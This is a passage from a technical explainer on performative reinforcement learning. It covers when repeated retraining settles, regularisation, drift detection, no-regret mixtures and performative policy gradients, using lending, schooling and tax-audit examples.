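   subject to d ≥ 0 and the flow condition from the linear program for constrained lending, with P_t in place of P.
3. It turns the solution into the next policy, π_{t+1}, and goes back to step 1.

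Unlike the fixed P in constrained lending, P_t changes every round, and the set of feasible occupancy measures changes with it. If borrowers start to default more often, no lending rule can keep as many people at high scores as before, so last month's solution may no longer be feasible. Proofs from performative prediction don't carry over directly, because the learner in that setting chooses from the same set of models every round.

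The term (λ/2)‖d‖² is a *regulariser*, a penalty that grows with the sum of the squared entries of d. Without it, the best solution sits at a corner of the feasible set, and a tiny change in rewards can move it to a different corner. In the two-action example, for instance, any θ above zero sends the learner all the way to b. With the penalty, there is exactly one best solution, and it moves gradually as the rewards change, with smaller moves for larger λ.

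To deal with the moving feasible set, the proof uses the *dual problem*, which attaches a price h(s) to the flow condition of each state. Wherever d(s, a) is positive, prices and occupancy are related by

d(s, a) = [r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)] / λ

The function h plays the role of the value function in Bellman's equation, and the bracket measures the advantage of action a in state s. The values of h can be any numbers, whatever P is, so the dual problem has the same search space every round. A change in P alters only the objective.

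The rest of the proof follows a change through one round. A change in d alters the rewards and transitions, which alter the best prices, which alter the next d. The *sensitivities* ε_r and ε_p limit the first of these effects:

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖

In principle, a change in P could have an unlimited effect on the dual problem, because prices can be arbitrarily large. But the best prices have a norm of at most 3S/(1 − γ)², where S is the number of states, and that is enough. Mandal and colleagues conclude that if

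λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

then every round shrinks the distance to a stable occupancy measure by at least a fixed proportion. The distance falls below δ after 2/(1 − μ) × ln(2/(δ(1 − γ))) rounds, where μ is the right-hand side of the condition divided by λ. With λ at twice the threshold, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that takes 31 rounds, or about two and a half years of monthly retraining.

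The theorem assumes that the bank knows r_t and P_t exactly. If the bank has only data from the deployed policy, the guarantee also requires overlap, meaning that the deployed policy must at least occasionally do whatever the best reply does often. A bank that has stopped lending to some group fails this condition. The number of samples needed per round grows as 1/δ⁴, so halving the distance δ takes 16 times as much data per round.

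### What such a strong regulariser does

Take 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01. The condition becomes

λ > 12 × 31.6 × (0.02 + 0.5) / 0.0001 ≈ 2 million

If rewards are between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 10 in total, but with two actions per state, every policy's penalty is at least about 5 million.

Completing the square in step 2 shows that the solution is the feasible occupancy measure closest to r/λ. At λ = 2 million, r/λ lies within about 0.000002 of zero, so the solution is almost exactly the one the bank would choose if every reward were zero, which spreads visits over states and actions as evenly as the transition rule allows. Retraining settles because the learner barely responds to rewards, and even replacing profits with losses would hardly change its occupancy measure.

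Mandal and colleagues also bound the loss from regularisation. Judged by the original rewards, the policy that retraining settles on falls short of the best reply to its own environment by at most a constant times S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶. In our example that is about 3.5 million times the constant, though the shortfall can't exceed 10. If the constant is 1, the bound is informative only when both sensitivities are below about 3 in 100 million. Mandal and colleagues expect a more careful analysis to improve these bounds.

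The condition on λ is sufficient but not necessary, and the two-action example shows how large the gap can be. With the regulariser, retraining follows the rule

θ_{t+1} = 1/2 − (ε(1 − γ)/λ) θ_t

or sets θ to zero if the result is negative. It settles from any starting point when λ is above ε(1 − γ), which is 0.02 for ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The theorem requires λ above 4,800 for the same problem.

| λ | What retraining does | Reward per step |
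|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Alternates between θ = 0 and θ = 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 0.04 | Settles at θ = 1/3 | 0.522 |
| 4,800 | Settles at almost exactly θ = 1/2 | 0.500 |

A regulariser of 0.04 brings the policy close to the optimal 0.525, but only because the penalty pulls it towards an even mix and the optimum in this example happens to lie in that direction.

Experiments also show retraining settling at much smaller values of λ. Mandal and colleagues used a *grid world*, a small map on which a learner steers a figure from a start cell to a goal worth 1. The learner loses 0.01 for an ordinary cell and 0.5 for a dangerous one. Other agents respond to the learner's policy and can override its moves, at a penalty of 0.05 each time. Each works from an altered map, so some interventions are unnecessary or harmful. A parameter β sets how sharply these agents respond, from choosing almost at random when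 β is low to nearly always picking what looks best to them when it is high.

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining settled when the response was smooth but did not settle at β = 200. With β = 10, it settled only if λ was large en, and larger values made it settle faster. The theorem also predicts that a smoother response and a larger λ help, but it requires a larger λ than the experiments needed. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, even a problem with a single state meets the theorem's condition only if ε_r is below about 0.000004.

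But λ = 1 is still a strong penalty in this grid world. A direct ten-step route from a single start cell incurs a penalty of about 2.3, while the discounted reward for reaching the goal is less than 0.4. The plots also track the distance between successive solutions, so they show whether retraining settles but not whether the learner reaches the goal efficiently.

### When people adjust slowly

The theorem assumes that the population has fully responded before the bank retrains. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead lets this month's environment depend on last month's as well as on the policy. The policy effect ι limits how much a change of policy moves the environment in one month. The carry-over κ, which must be below 1, limits how much of a difference in last month's environment survives into this month.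 If the bank keeps the same policy, the environment approaches a limit, and with κ = 0.9 at most about a tenth of the original distance from that limit remains after 22 months.

Ordinary retraining updates the policy every round, while the environment is still changing. *Delayed repeated retraining* keeps each policy for k rounds and then trains on data from the last round. *Mixed delayed repeated retraining* (MDRR) also waits k rounds but trains on data from all of them, with v times as many samples from each round as from the one before. With k = 3 and v = 2, it takes one seventh of its samples from the first round, two sevenths from the second and four sevenths from the third.

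Rank and colleagues prove that all three methods settle if λ is large enough. When the learner works from samples, the required λ is proportional to κ for ordinary retraining and to ι for the two delayed methods. If borrowers respond weakly to the policy and slowly overall, with ι = 0.01 and κ = 0.9 for example, using a delayed method makes the required λ about 90 times smaller. The required λ still grows like S^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴, as in the original theorem.

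Waiting also takes time. The theorem for delayed retraining with exact knowledge of the environment sets

k = ln(Δ/(δι)) / ln(1/κ)

where Δ is the largest change the environment can make in one round. For Δ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the same ι and κ, k is 66 rounds. A bank that followed this monthly would update its policy every five and a half years, and the theorem requires several updates. Delayed retraining needs fewer updates than ordinary retraining, but it may need more rounds in total.

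MDRR needs less data per round than delayed retraining. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, its busiest round needs about 37% as many samples as the one round whose data delayed retraining uses. The theorem requires v to be above 1/κ, so it covers v = 1.1 only if κ is above 0.91. This requirement makes sense because old data are useful only if the environment has changed little since they were collected.

Rank and colleagues tested the three methods in a similar grid world with λ = 0.1. The second agent's policy was a weighted average of its previous policy and its new response, and each method collected 1,000 trajectories per round. MDRR settled fastest whether the new response had a weight of 0.5 or 0.15, although it retrained only every third round. Changing k or v made little difference. The runs lasted 12,000 deployments, which would take 1,000 years for a bank that deployed once a month. Rank and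 colleagues measured the distance to the average of each run's last ten occupancy measures, so this result also concerns settling rather than reward.

### Larger problems and corrupted data

The original condition quickly becomes stricter as the number of states grows. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) instead assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in n known features, as in the L-UCBFair algorithm. The population's response can change these features' weights but not the features themselves. The regulariser then penalises only the feature totals of an occupancy measure.

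For a problem without special features, their condition on λ is weaker than the original by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³. But it also limits how strongly transitions may respond, and a larger λ can't compensate if they exceed that limit. In our example with 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the limit on the transition sensitivity is about 0.00009 if we set the constants as Mandal and Radanović do, so a sensitivity of 0.01 is far too large. If both sensitivities are 0.00005, their condition requires λ above 0.02, compared with about 10,000 for the original. The penalty is then at most 1, in a problem where the total reward can reach 10. This is the first of these guarantees under which rewards still influence the learner's policy, but it covers only populations that hardly respond.

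The bounds contain the number of features n instead of the number of states S, but this helps less on large problems than it seems to, because the theorem's assumption requires n to grow with S. The theorem assumes that any two different occupancy measures also differ in their feature totals, by at least a fixed proportion. Even in a fixed environment, if all S states are reachable and each has A actions, the possible occupancy measures have S(A − 1) dimensions, so n features can tell them apart only if n is at least S(A − 1). A bank with 100 credit scores and two decisions would need at least 100 features.

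Mandal and Radanović also show that the framework covers an opponent who responds to the learner's policy in the same smooth way as the agents in the grid world. Their bound on the sensitivity grows with β, which fits the failure at β = 200.

Retraining also gives outsiders a way to influence the policy, because each round uses new data. For example, someone could use fake accounts to feed a recommender system false reactions. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025), an adversary can replace the reward and the next state in a small fraction of the samples with arbitrary values. A single enormous false reward can badly distort an ordinary average, so the proposed method takes the median of each component of the reward-dependent gradient, discards the samples furthest from it, and averages the rest. It also adds a small constant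 to every entry of the occupancy measure, so that the next policy gives every action some probability.

If the adversary corrupts a fraction q of the samples, the final distance between robust retraining and a stable policy is at most a term proportional to √q plus terms that don't depend on q. Cutting the corruption from 4% to 1% therefore halves the first term. Pollatos and colleagues tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid where a cell became less rewarding the more often the policy visited it. With 1% of samples corrupted, larger false rewards made ordinary retraining swing more widely but had almost no effect on the robust version. Both versions got worse as the corrupted fraction rose.

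These runs used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.001. The original theorem for sampled data would require a λ of more than a trillion. In this grid, only the rewards responded to the policy and the transitions were fixed, so the experiment doesn't test retraining when the feasible set changes.

### When is settling worth having?

Sometimes the cycle of retraining is clearly worse than a stable policy. Suppose a tax authority audits either restaurants or builders each year, and each trade cheats if its chance of an audit is below one half. If the authority audits restaurants, it learns afterwards that the builders cheated. It switches to builders, and then the restaurants cheat. Each year it audits the honest trade while the other cheats. If the authority chose by tossing a coin, neither trade would cheat. Neither would look like a better target than the other, so the coin toss is stable.

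Retraining never reaches the coin toss unless it starts there, because it always jumps from one extreme to the other. A regulariser makes the jumps smaller but doesn't end them, because however close the policy gets to one half, one trade is slightly below it and cheats. The theorems don't apply because the response jumps, so its sensitivity isn't finite. Mandal notes that without a sensitivity bound there may be no single stable policy, though drawing at random from several policies can achieve a weaker kind of stability.

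In other cases, retraining settles on a bad outcome. Suppose a bank approves a fraction θ of a group's applicants, and people invest in their credit only if they think they can get a loan, so that 50% + 40% × θ of them would repay. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, the average loan earns 2θ − 1.5. Approving everyone earns 0.5 per applicant and is stable. Refusing everyone earns nothing and is also stable, because lending to people who expect a refusal loses 1.5 per loan on average. If the bank starts with an approval rate below 75%, retraining leads it to refuse everyone.

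Regularisation makes this case worse. With γ = 0.9, approving everyone is no longer stable once λ exceeds 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.15, the only stable policy is to refuse everyone. Above 0.15, the bank approves some applicants at random. As λ grows, the probability of approval approaches one half, where the bank loses 0.25 per applicant and does worse than under either of the original stable policies.

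All the convergence theorems above rely on each round of retraining bringing any two starting points closer together, which means there can be only one resting point. They therefore can't cover a population with both a good and a bad stable outcome, unless the regulariser is strong enough to replace both with a single one.

Settling is most useful when the population responds weakly. Mandal and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy retraining reaches and the optimal policy shrinks to zero as the sensitivities do, and so do Mandal and Radanović. The bank then gets a nearly optimal policy, forecasts that match what happens, and a rule that applicants can rely on from one year to the next. When the population responds strongly, accurate forecasts are much weaker evidence that the policy is good. The bank that refuses everyone correctly predicts that a loan to this group would lose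 money, and retraining confirms this every month. To discover the better outcome, it would have to approve more than 75% of applicants and keep doing so until people respond.

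## Do methods built for changing environments help?

When a bank's data keep going out of date, it can use two kinds of methods that don't assume a fixed environment. Drift-tracking methods detect changes and discard old data. No-regret methods assume that an adversary decides what happens next, and aim to do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Drift tracking is better suited to recessions than to borrowers who respond to the bank. No-regret learning works well with such borrowers when the bank makes one-step predictions, but only partly when it makes sequences of decisions.

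### Tracking a drifting environment

Drift-tracking methods aim for low *dynamic regret*, the reward lost compared with a benchmark that switches to the best policy whenever the environment changes. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that dynamic regret cannot be bounded without further assumptions. If everything changes every month, what a method learns in one month is no use in the next.

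The usual assumption is a *variation budget*, a cap on the total amount of change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define the budget for transitions as

B_p = Σₜ max over s, a of ‖Pₜ₊₁(· | s, a) − Pₜ(· | s, a)‖₁

and a budget B_r for rewards in the same way. Their algorithm estimates the environment from a sliding window of recent data, then plans for the most favourable environment that fits those estimates. A naive version can go badly wrong, because the window may mix data from several environments. Getting from one state to another can then appear to take about as many steps as the window is long, even if it never really took more than a few. Cheung and colleagues fix this by letting the learner consider a wider range of environments. Up to constants and logarithms, regret over T steps is then at most

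D S^(2/3) A^(1/2) (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) T^(3/4)

for S states and A actions, where D is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. With ten states, two actions, D = 10 and a total budget of 1, this bound beats the worst possible regret only after about 19 million steps.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed detecting changes instead. Their method, MASTER, runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts when the results are worse than a fixed environment would allow. For L changes of total size Δ, they derived a regret bound of order min(√(LT), Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3)), which would be the best possible, and the method does not need to know L or Δ in advance.

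Later papers found problems with both MASTER's detector and its proof. Gerogiannis (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that the detector doesn't trigger within any practical time, so the method amounts to restarting at random. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, calculated that it needs at least about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes to trigger, which is some 460 billion years at one episode per second. They also found an error in MASTER's proof that they don't think anyone can repair. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of MASTER's random schedule, but keeps using the old probabilities.

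Their replacement, DARLING, runs a *probing episode* at regular intervals, in which it chooses actions at random and uses the results only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed. If a test signals a change, the underlying learner starts again from scratch. The actions are random because a learner that has settled on a policy rarely tries other actions and would miss changes that affect them. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for problems without states in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. A bank, however, would have to lend at random during probing episodes. With N changes in T episodes of H steps, DARLING's regret is of order √(SAH³NT), and Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The changes must be far enough apart, and the probes must be able to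 reach the states where they occur.

### When the learner causes the drift

These guarantees all assume that the learner does not cause the changes. Cheung and colleagues specify that rewards and transitions vary independently of the policy, and in Wei and Luo's model all the reward functions are fixed before the learner starts. If the learner does cause the changes, the algorithms will still run, but the guarantees may be useless.

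Take the tax authority that always audits whichever trade cheated last year. Taxpayers' behaviour flips every year, so an observer counts about T changes in T years. A bound like √(SAH³NT) then grows in proportion to T, and the authority could lose that much by doing nothing sensible at all. An authority that tosses a coin every year faces the same taxpayers and sees no change. The "drift" comes entirely from the first authority's own updates. If people respond smoothly, with sensitivity ε_p, the budget satisfies roughly

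B_p ≤ ε_p Σₜ ‖πₜ₊₁ − πₜ‖

so it stays small as long as the policy settles. Whether the policy settles is what we wanted to find out in the first place.

Dynamic regret is also a problematic benchmark because it compares this month's policy with the best policy for this month's environment, ignoring that the other policy would have produced a different environment. Zero dynamic regret therefore guarantees only that the learner is performatively stable at every step. For instance, the bank whose retraining led it to refuse everyone has no dynamic regret.

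Probing can even hide self-caused change. If people respond at once to whatever policy is in force, every probing episode samples the environment that random lending produces, which stays the same however much the bank's usual policy has changed. The detector therefore reacts only to outside changes. This could help distinguish outside changes from self-caused ones, but the underlying learner would still treat a changing environment as fixed.

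Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish drift caused by predictions from other drift, according to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own test divides a feature such as credit score into bands, gives alternate bands opposite predictions regardless of anyone's record, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a band fills up whenever it gets the favourable prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, the false alarm rate was between 0% and 20%, and the test detected less when an ordinary classifier handled more of the cases. A bank that used the test would have to refuse some good applicants purely because of their band. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the causal process has changed, because most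 definitions refer only to a change in the data.

Separating the two sources does pay off. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time t as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

where D(θ) responds to the deployed model θ, Pₜ drifts for outside reasons, and αₜ is the outside share. The stable model now moves as Pₜ does. If the response is weak enough and the loss is suitably curved, the total extra loss from retraining, compared with these moving stable models, is at most a constant times one plus the distance they travel. With no outside drift they don't travel, so the total stays bounded however long the learner runs. An outside share of at least one half also lets the population respond twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. But this is a result about prediction, not MDPs, and the target is still a stable model.

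### Learning against an adversary

*Performative Prediction* contains an example in which retraining never settles. We could picture a school that forecasts its pupils' chance of graduating as a number θ between 0 and 1. If θ is at most 1/2, the school provides extra help and the pupils graduate (z = 1). If θ is above 1/2, it provides no help and they drop out (z = 0). The loss is (z − θ)². After a forecast of 0, the school sees that everyone graduated and retrains to 1. Then everyone drops out, and it retrains to 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each has the maximum possible loss of 1.

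No single forecast is stable here, but the school could use a *mixture*, drawing one of several models at random for each cohort. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. An even mixture of 0 and 1 is far from stable, because its loss is always 1, while a fixed forecast of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4 on the same pupils. An even mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 is nearly stable. Half its cohorts graduate and half drop out, so the best fixed forecast for those pupils is 1/2, and its loss of 0.25 is only slightly below the mixture's loss of 0.51² = 0.2601.

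The school can find such a mixture by retraining on all past cohorts instead of only the latest. If its first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, alternating between 1/2 and a number that falls towards 1/2.

Farina and Perdomo show that this is an instance of a general rule. A learner's *regret* here is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the same data. A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing the current model. Online gradient descent, which takes a small step after every data point, is one example. The guarantee also covers a population that reacts to the model, because such a population is a particular kind of adversary, and usually a mild one.

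The theorem concerns a mixture that draws one of the algorithm's T models uniformly at random. On average over the data, no fixed model can beat this mixture by more than Regret/T. This holds because the regret guarantee covers the losses the learner recorded, and each model's expected loss on its own population differs from its recorded loss only by sampling noise, which averages to zero. The bound shrinks like 1/√T for convex losses and like (log T)/T for strongly convex losses, such as the school's. With the school's numbers, it is (1 + ln T)/T, or 0.056 after 100 cohorts.

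Randomising makes this easy. Without it, the problem can be hard even if people respond smoothly, so that a single stable model exists. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding this model is PPAD-complete once the response is strong enough. That makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which researchers don't expect an efficient algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo also allow the data to depend on the whole history of models and on outside events, so the bank doesn't have to work out whether its customers or a recession caused a change. However, the benchmark is weaker because it is one fixed model for the entire period, which may be a poor standard if the period contains both a boom and a recession.

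### Why sequences of decisions are harder

In an MDP, no-regret learning still works if an adversary controls only the rewards. If the adversary also controls the transitions, the problem becomes very hard. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) explains why. The usual algorithms search over occupancy measures, but a fixed policy no longer has a fixed occupancy measure. Keeping regret low is computationally hard even if the learner sees every reward and transition rule afterwards. If it sees only its own trajectory and rewards, its regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

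With S states, A actions and H steps, the best achievable regret over K episodes is about √((SA)ᴴK), measured against policies that may use the whole history of the episode. For ten states, two actions and 12 monthly decisions, this bound is informative only after about 28 trillion episodes. If only one of the 12 steps can change, and it is known which one, the algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues needs about 400 episodes. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. These are worst cases, and borrowers aren't trying to make the bank lose money. But the worst cases still rule out proving an assumption-free theorem by the method that works for prediction.

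Mandal examines how much of the result survives, and distinguishes two kinds of stable mixture. Both judge an alternative policy π′ in the environments that the mixture's own policies produce. Let Δ_π(s) be the gain from choosing like π′ once in state s and then going back to π. The gaps are then

global: max over π′ of E Σₛ d_π′(s) Δ_π(s) / (1 − γ)

local: max over π′ of E Σₛ d_π(s) Δ_π(s) / (1 − γ)

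where E averages over the policies in the mixture and d is how often a policy visits each state, here scaled to add up to 1. The global gap is the real advantage of switching to π′. The local gap weights each state by how often the *current* policy visits it, so it measures only whether small changes would help.

The local gap is much easier to reduce, because the learner can observe everything in it. Mandal uses *Hedge*, a standard no-regret algorithm, separately in every state:

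πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) exp(η wₜ(s) Qₜ(s, a))

Here Qₜ(s, a) is the long-run value of action a under the current policy, wₜ(s) is how often that policy visits s, and η is a step size. Actions with higher values gain probability, and do so faster in states that come up often. For any response whatsoever, including one that jumps, an even mixture of the policies from T rounds has a local gap of at most

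√(S ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)²

With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, reducing this to 1, a tenth of the most any policy can earn, takes about 35,000 deployments. The version that learns from samples also has to try every action from each state it has sampled, following the current policy afterwards. That is possible in a simulator, but a bank can't return an applicant to a score of 600 to see what a refusal would have done.

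### The survival chain

Mandal's main counterexample is a chain of stages that pays off only if the process survives all of them. Suppose a courier has to pass two junctions, turning left or right at each, and other drivers crowd whichever turn the courier favours. A clear turn is always fine. A crowded one makes the delivery fail half the time. (In Mandal's notation, this is a chain with two stages and ε = 0.25.)

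A courier who chooses evenly gets past each junction with probability 0.75 and delivers with probability 0.75² = 0.5625, whichever side is crowded. An even mixture of two policies produces both traffic patterns: one turns left slightly more than half the time, which crowds the left, and the other turns left slightly less than half the time, which crowds the right. Under either policy, the courier delivers with probability close to 0.5625.

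The courier can do better on those roads by turning left at both junctions, which succeeds with probability 1 when the left is clear and 0.25 when it is crowded, an average of 0.625. Neither change helps on its own. Turning left at the first junction and choosing evenly at the second succeeds with probability 0.75 when the left is clear and 0.375 when it is crowded, which averages 0.5625 again. Changing only the choice at the second junction doesn't help either. The local gap is therefore practically zero, because a first-order test measures the effect of each change separately.

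No other mixture fixes this. Whatever policy the courier uses, its success rate in the traffic it creates is at most 0.5625. In either traffic pattern, "always left" and "always right" average 0.625, so at least one of them beats any mixture by 0.0625 or more in the traffic that mixture creates. With ten junctions, the even policy delivers about 6% of the time, while the two constant policies average 50%.

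However, if the courier took this advice and always turned left, drivers would crowd the left and the success rate would fall to 0.25. The even policy is the best one available once we account for its effect on traffic. Global stability would guarantee that nobody could find a better policy in the records, but here the records are misleading, and a courier who acts on them does worse.

### Limiting how far the transitions can move

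Global stability becomes possible, approximately, if the transitions never move far. Mandal assumes that there is some reference rule P̄ with

‖P_π(· | s, a) − P̄(· | s, a)‖₁ ≤ ε_P

for every policy, state and action. This is weaker than the sensitivity bound that repeated retraining needs, because the transitions may jump as abruptly as they like within the range. The rewards can respond in any way at all. Hedge without the weights wₜ(s) then produces a mixture whose global gap is at most

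√(ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)² + γε_P / (1 − γ)³

Only the first term vanishes over time. If only the rewards respond to the policy, ε_P is zero and the result for prediction carries over completely. Otherwise, the second term leaves a gap that depends heavily on how far ahead the bank looks. Suppose the policy can shift at most half a percentage point of probability, so ε_P = 0.01. With γ = 0.5, the gap is 0.04 out of a possible total reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the gap is 9 out of a possible 10, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

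Some gap has to remain in the worst case, though for a patient learner with plenty of data it could be far smaller than the upper bound of 9. Mandal proves a lower bound of γε_P / (8(1 − γ)), using a problem with K actions in which one hidden action is slightly better than the rest until the learner relies on it. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.011, roughly 800 times smaller than the upper bound. It applies only to learners that have seen at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, or about 8,300 for 20 actions. The survival chain gives a lower bound that holds for any amount of data, but that bound is even smaller because it is proportional to ε_P².

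### What a mixture means for the people subject to it

A stable mixture can perform badly. Farina and Perdomo point to cases in which the stable solutions have the highest loss of all when the loss accounts for each model's effect on the population.

Even a mixture with nearly the lowest loss can be bad for people. The school's mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 is almost exactly as accurate as the best single forecast, 1/2. But under a fixed forecast of 1/2 every pupil gets help and graduates, while under the mixture half the cohorts get no help and drop out. The loss measures only accuracy, so a no-regret algorithm does not favor the forecast under which more pupils graduate.

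Both theorems also assume that people respond to the model or policy drawn, not to the lottery that draws it. That is reasonable for pupils who get help or don't, but much less so for borrowers who must decide whether to invest in their credit before the bank makes its draw. In the earlier lending example, 50% + 40% × θ of applicants repay when the approval rate is θ. Suppose the bank mixes evenly between approving everyone and refusing everyone. If applicants know which policy is in force, the bank earns 0.5 per applicant in the months when it approves everyone and nothing in the others, an average of 0.25. This mixture is stable, although always approving would earn twice as much. If applicants know only that their odds are even, 70% would repay in any month, and the same mixture loses 0.25 per applicant on average. Mandal notes that a population that responds to the odds needs a different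 model, in which the environment depends on the mixture as a whole.

Applicants may also object, because two people with identical records can get different answers if they apply in different months, and neither could have known which month was better. At the rate in Mandal's theorem, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² policies. Even a modest guarantee could therefore require the bank to choose at random among hundreds of lending rules, and it might have to explain each one to the people it refused.

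## Do policy gradients and value learning still find the best policy?

Retraining and no-regret learning are designed to reach stability, so they won't necessarily find the policy that does best once people have responded to it. Policy gradients are designed to increase the policy's value, although their standard formula leaves out people's response. Adding the missing terms corrects the formula, but the bank has to know how people respond or find out by experiment.

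### What the ordinary gradient leaves out

The *policy gradient theorem* gives the slope of a policy's value with respect to its parameters:

∇V = E Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here A(s, a) is the *advantage*, the long-run gain from taking action a in state s instead of following the policy there. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely. So the policy shifts towards actions that turned out better than usual.

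The formula is popular because a bank can estimate it from its own records without a model of the environment. The probability of any sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of the bank's choices and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. In a standard MDP, P doesn't depend on the bank's parameters, so the environment's part of the sum drops out of the slope. That part remains in a performative MDP because P changes with those parameters.

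Take the platform that shows video a with probability θ and video b otherwise, with rewards of 1/2 − εθ and 1/2 + εθ. If the rewards were fixed at their current levels, raising θ would change the average reward at the rate

r(a) − r(b) = −2εθ

This is negative whenever θ is above zero, so the ordinary gradient pushes θ to 0. Retraining also ends there, only faster. Mandal and colleagues prove more generally that, given a regulariser, taking gradient steps instead of optimising fully still leads to a stable policy. Similarly, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, find that when several learners each follow their own policy gradient, they approach a stable equilibrium, up to an error that accounts for the performative effects.

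But the rewards do move. When θ rises, the reward for a falls at rate ε and the reward for b rises at rate ε. The platform shows a with probability θ and b with probability 1 − θ, so the average effect is

−εθ + ε(1 − θ) = ε(1 − 2θ)

Adding this to the ordinary gradient gives ε(1 − 4θ), which is zero at the optimal policy, θ = 1/4. With ε = 0.2, the numbers are:

| θ | Ordinary gradient | Missing term | Sum |
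|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

At θ = 0.1 the ordinary gradient has the wrong sign.

### The performative policy gradient

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, extend the theorem to any performative MDP whose rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy. The new formula has one extra term for rewards and one for transitions:

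∇V = E Σ γᵗ [ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) ∇log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the two-action example, the reward term is the missing ε(1 − 2θ). The transition term matters when the policy changes which state people move to. Suppose an applicant who repays moves to a state worth 10 and one who defaults moves to a state worth 4. If changing the policy raises the chance of repayment at rate 0.4, the transition term adds 0.9 × 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.16 to the slope.

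Basu and colleagues print the theorem with A(sₜ, aₜ) as a weight where γV(sₜ₊₁) should be. The advantage of giving a loan is the same whether the borrower later repays or defaults, and any rise in the probability of repayment comes with an equal fall in the probability of default, so the printed term averages to zero. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, because it uses the reward collected after each decision, which depends on whether the borrower repaid. A lemma in the same paper, which compares the values of two policies, also has the correct weight.

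The algorithm, PePG, repeats these steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and record a batch of trajectories, meaning sequences of states, actions and rewards.
2. Add up the discounted rewards that followed each decision, and subtract a neural network's estimate of what the state was worth. The difference is the estimated advantage.
3. Multiply it by ∇log π + ∇log P, add ∇r, and average over the batch.
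4. Move the policy's parameters a small step in that direction, and refit the network to the new data.

The bank knows ∇log π because it wrote the policy, but it can't get ∇log P or ∇r from trajectories collected under a single policy. The records show how many people repaid, but not how many more would have repaid under a slightly different rule. Estimating that difference requires a model of how people respond to the policy.

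Basu and colleagues work out exact gradients for a family of models in which rewards are linear in the policy's parameters and transition probabilities are exponential in them. These assumptions make proofs easier but are odd as a description of people. The policies are *softmax* policies, which turn a score θ(s, a) for each action into a probability. Adding 1 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet in this family it raises every reward, up to a cap. A real population can react only to what the bank does, so a bank couldn't raise its profit this way.

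Another option is to learn the response from data. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) treats this as a causal inference problem. It assumes that people are boundedly rational, so their responses vary in only a few ways, and it trains a differentiable classifier to stand in for the full response. The learner can then update the policy using the gradient through the classifier. This still requires data from several deployed policies, because data from a single policy can't show how the response changes when the policy does.

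A rough model of how the population responds can be good enough. Suppose the platform in the two-action example measures today's rewards correctly but estimates their response to the policy at k times its true strength. Its estimated gradient is then zero at θ = k/(2 + 2k) instead of 1/4. If the estimate is half or twice the true strength, the platform settles at θ = 1/6 or 1/3. Either way, it earns 0.522, compared with 0.525 at the optimum and 0.5 at the stable policy, so it gets almost 90% of the possible gain over the stable policy. If it gets the sign of the response wrong, it gains nothing.

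### How well does PePG do?

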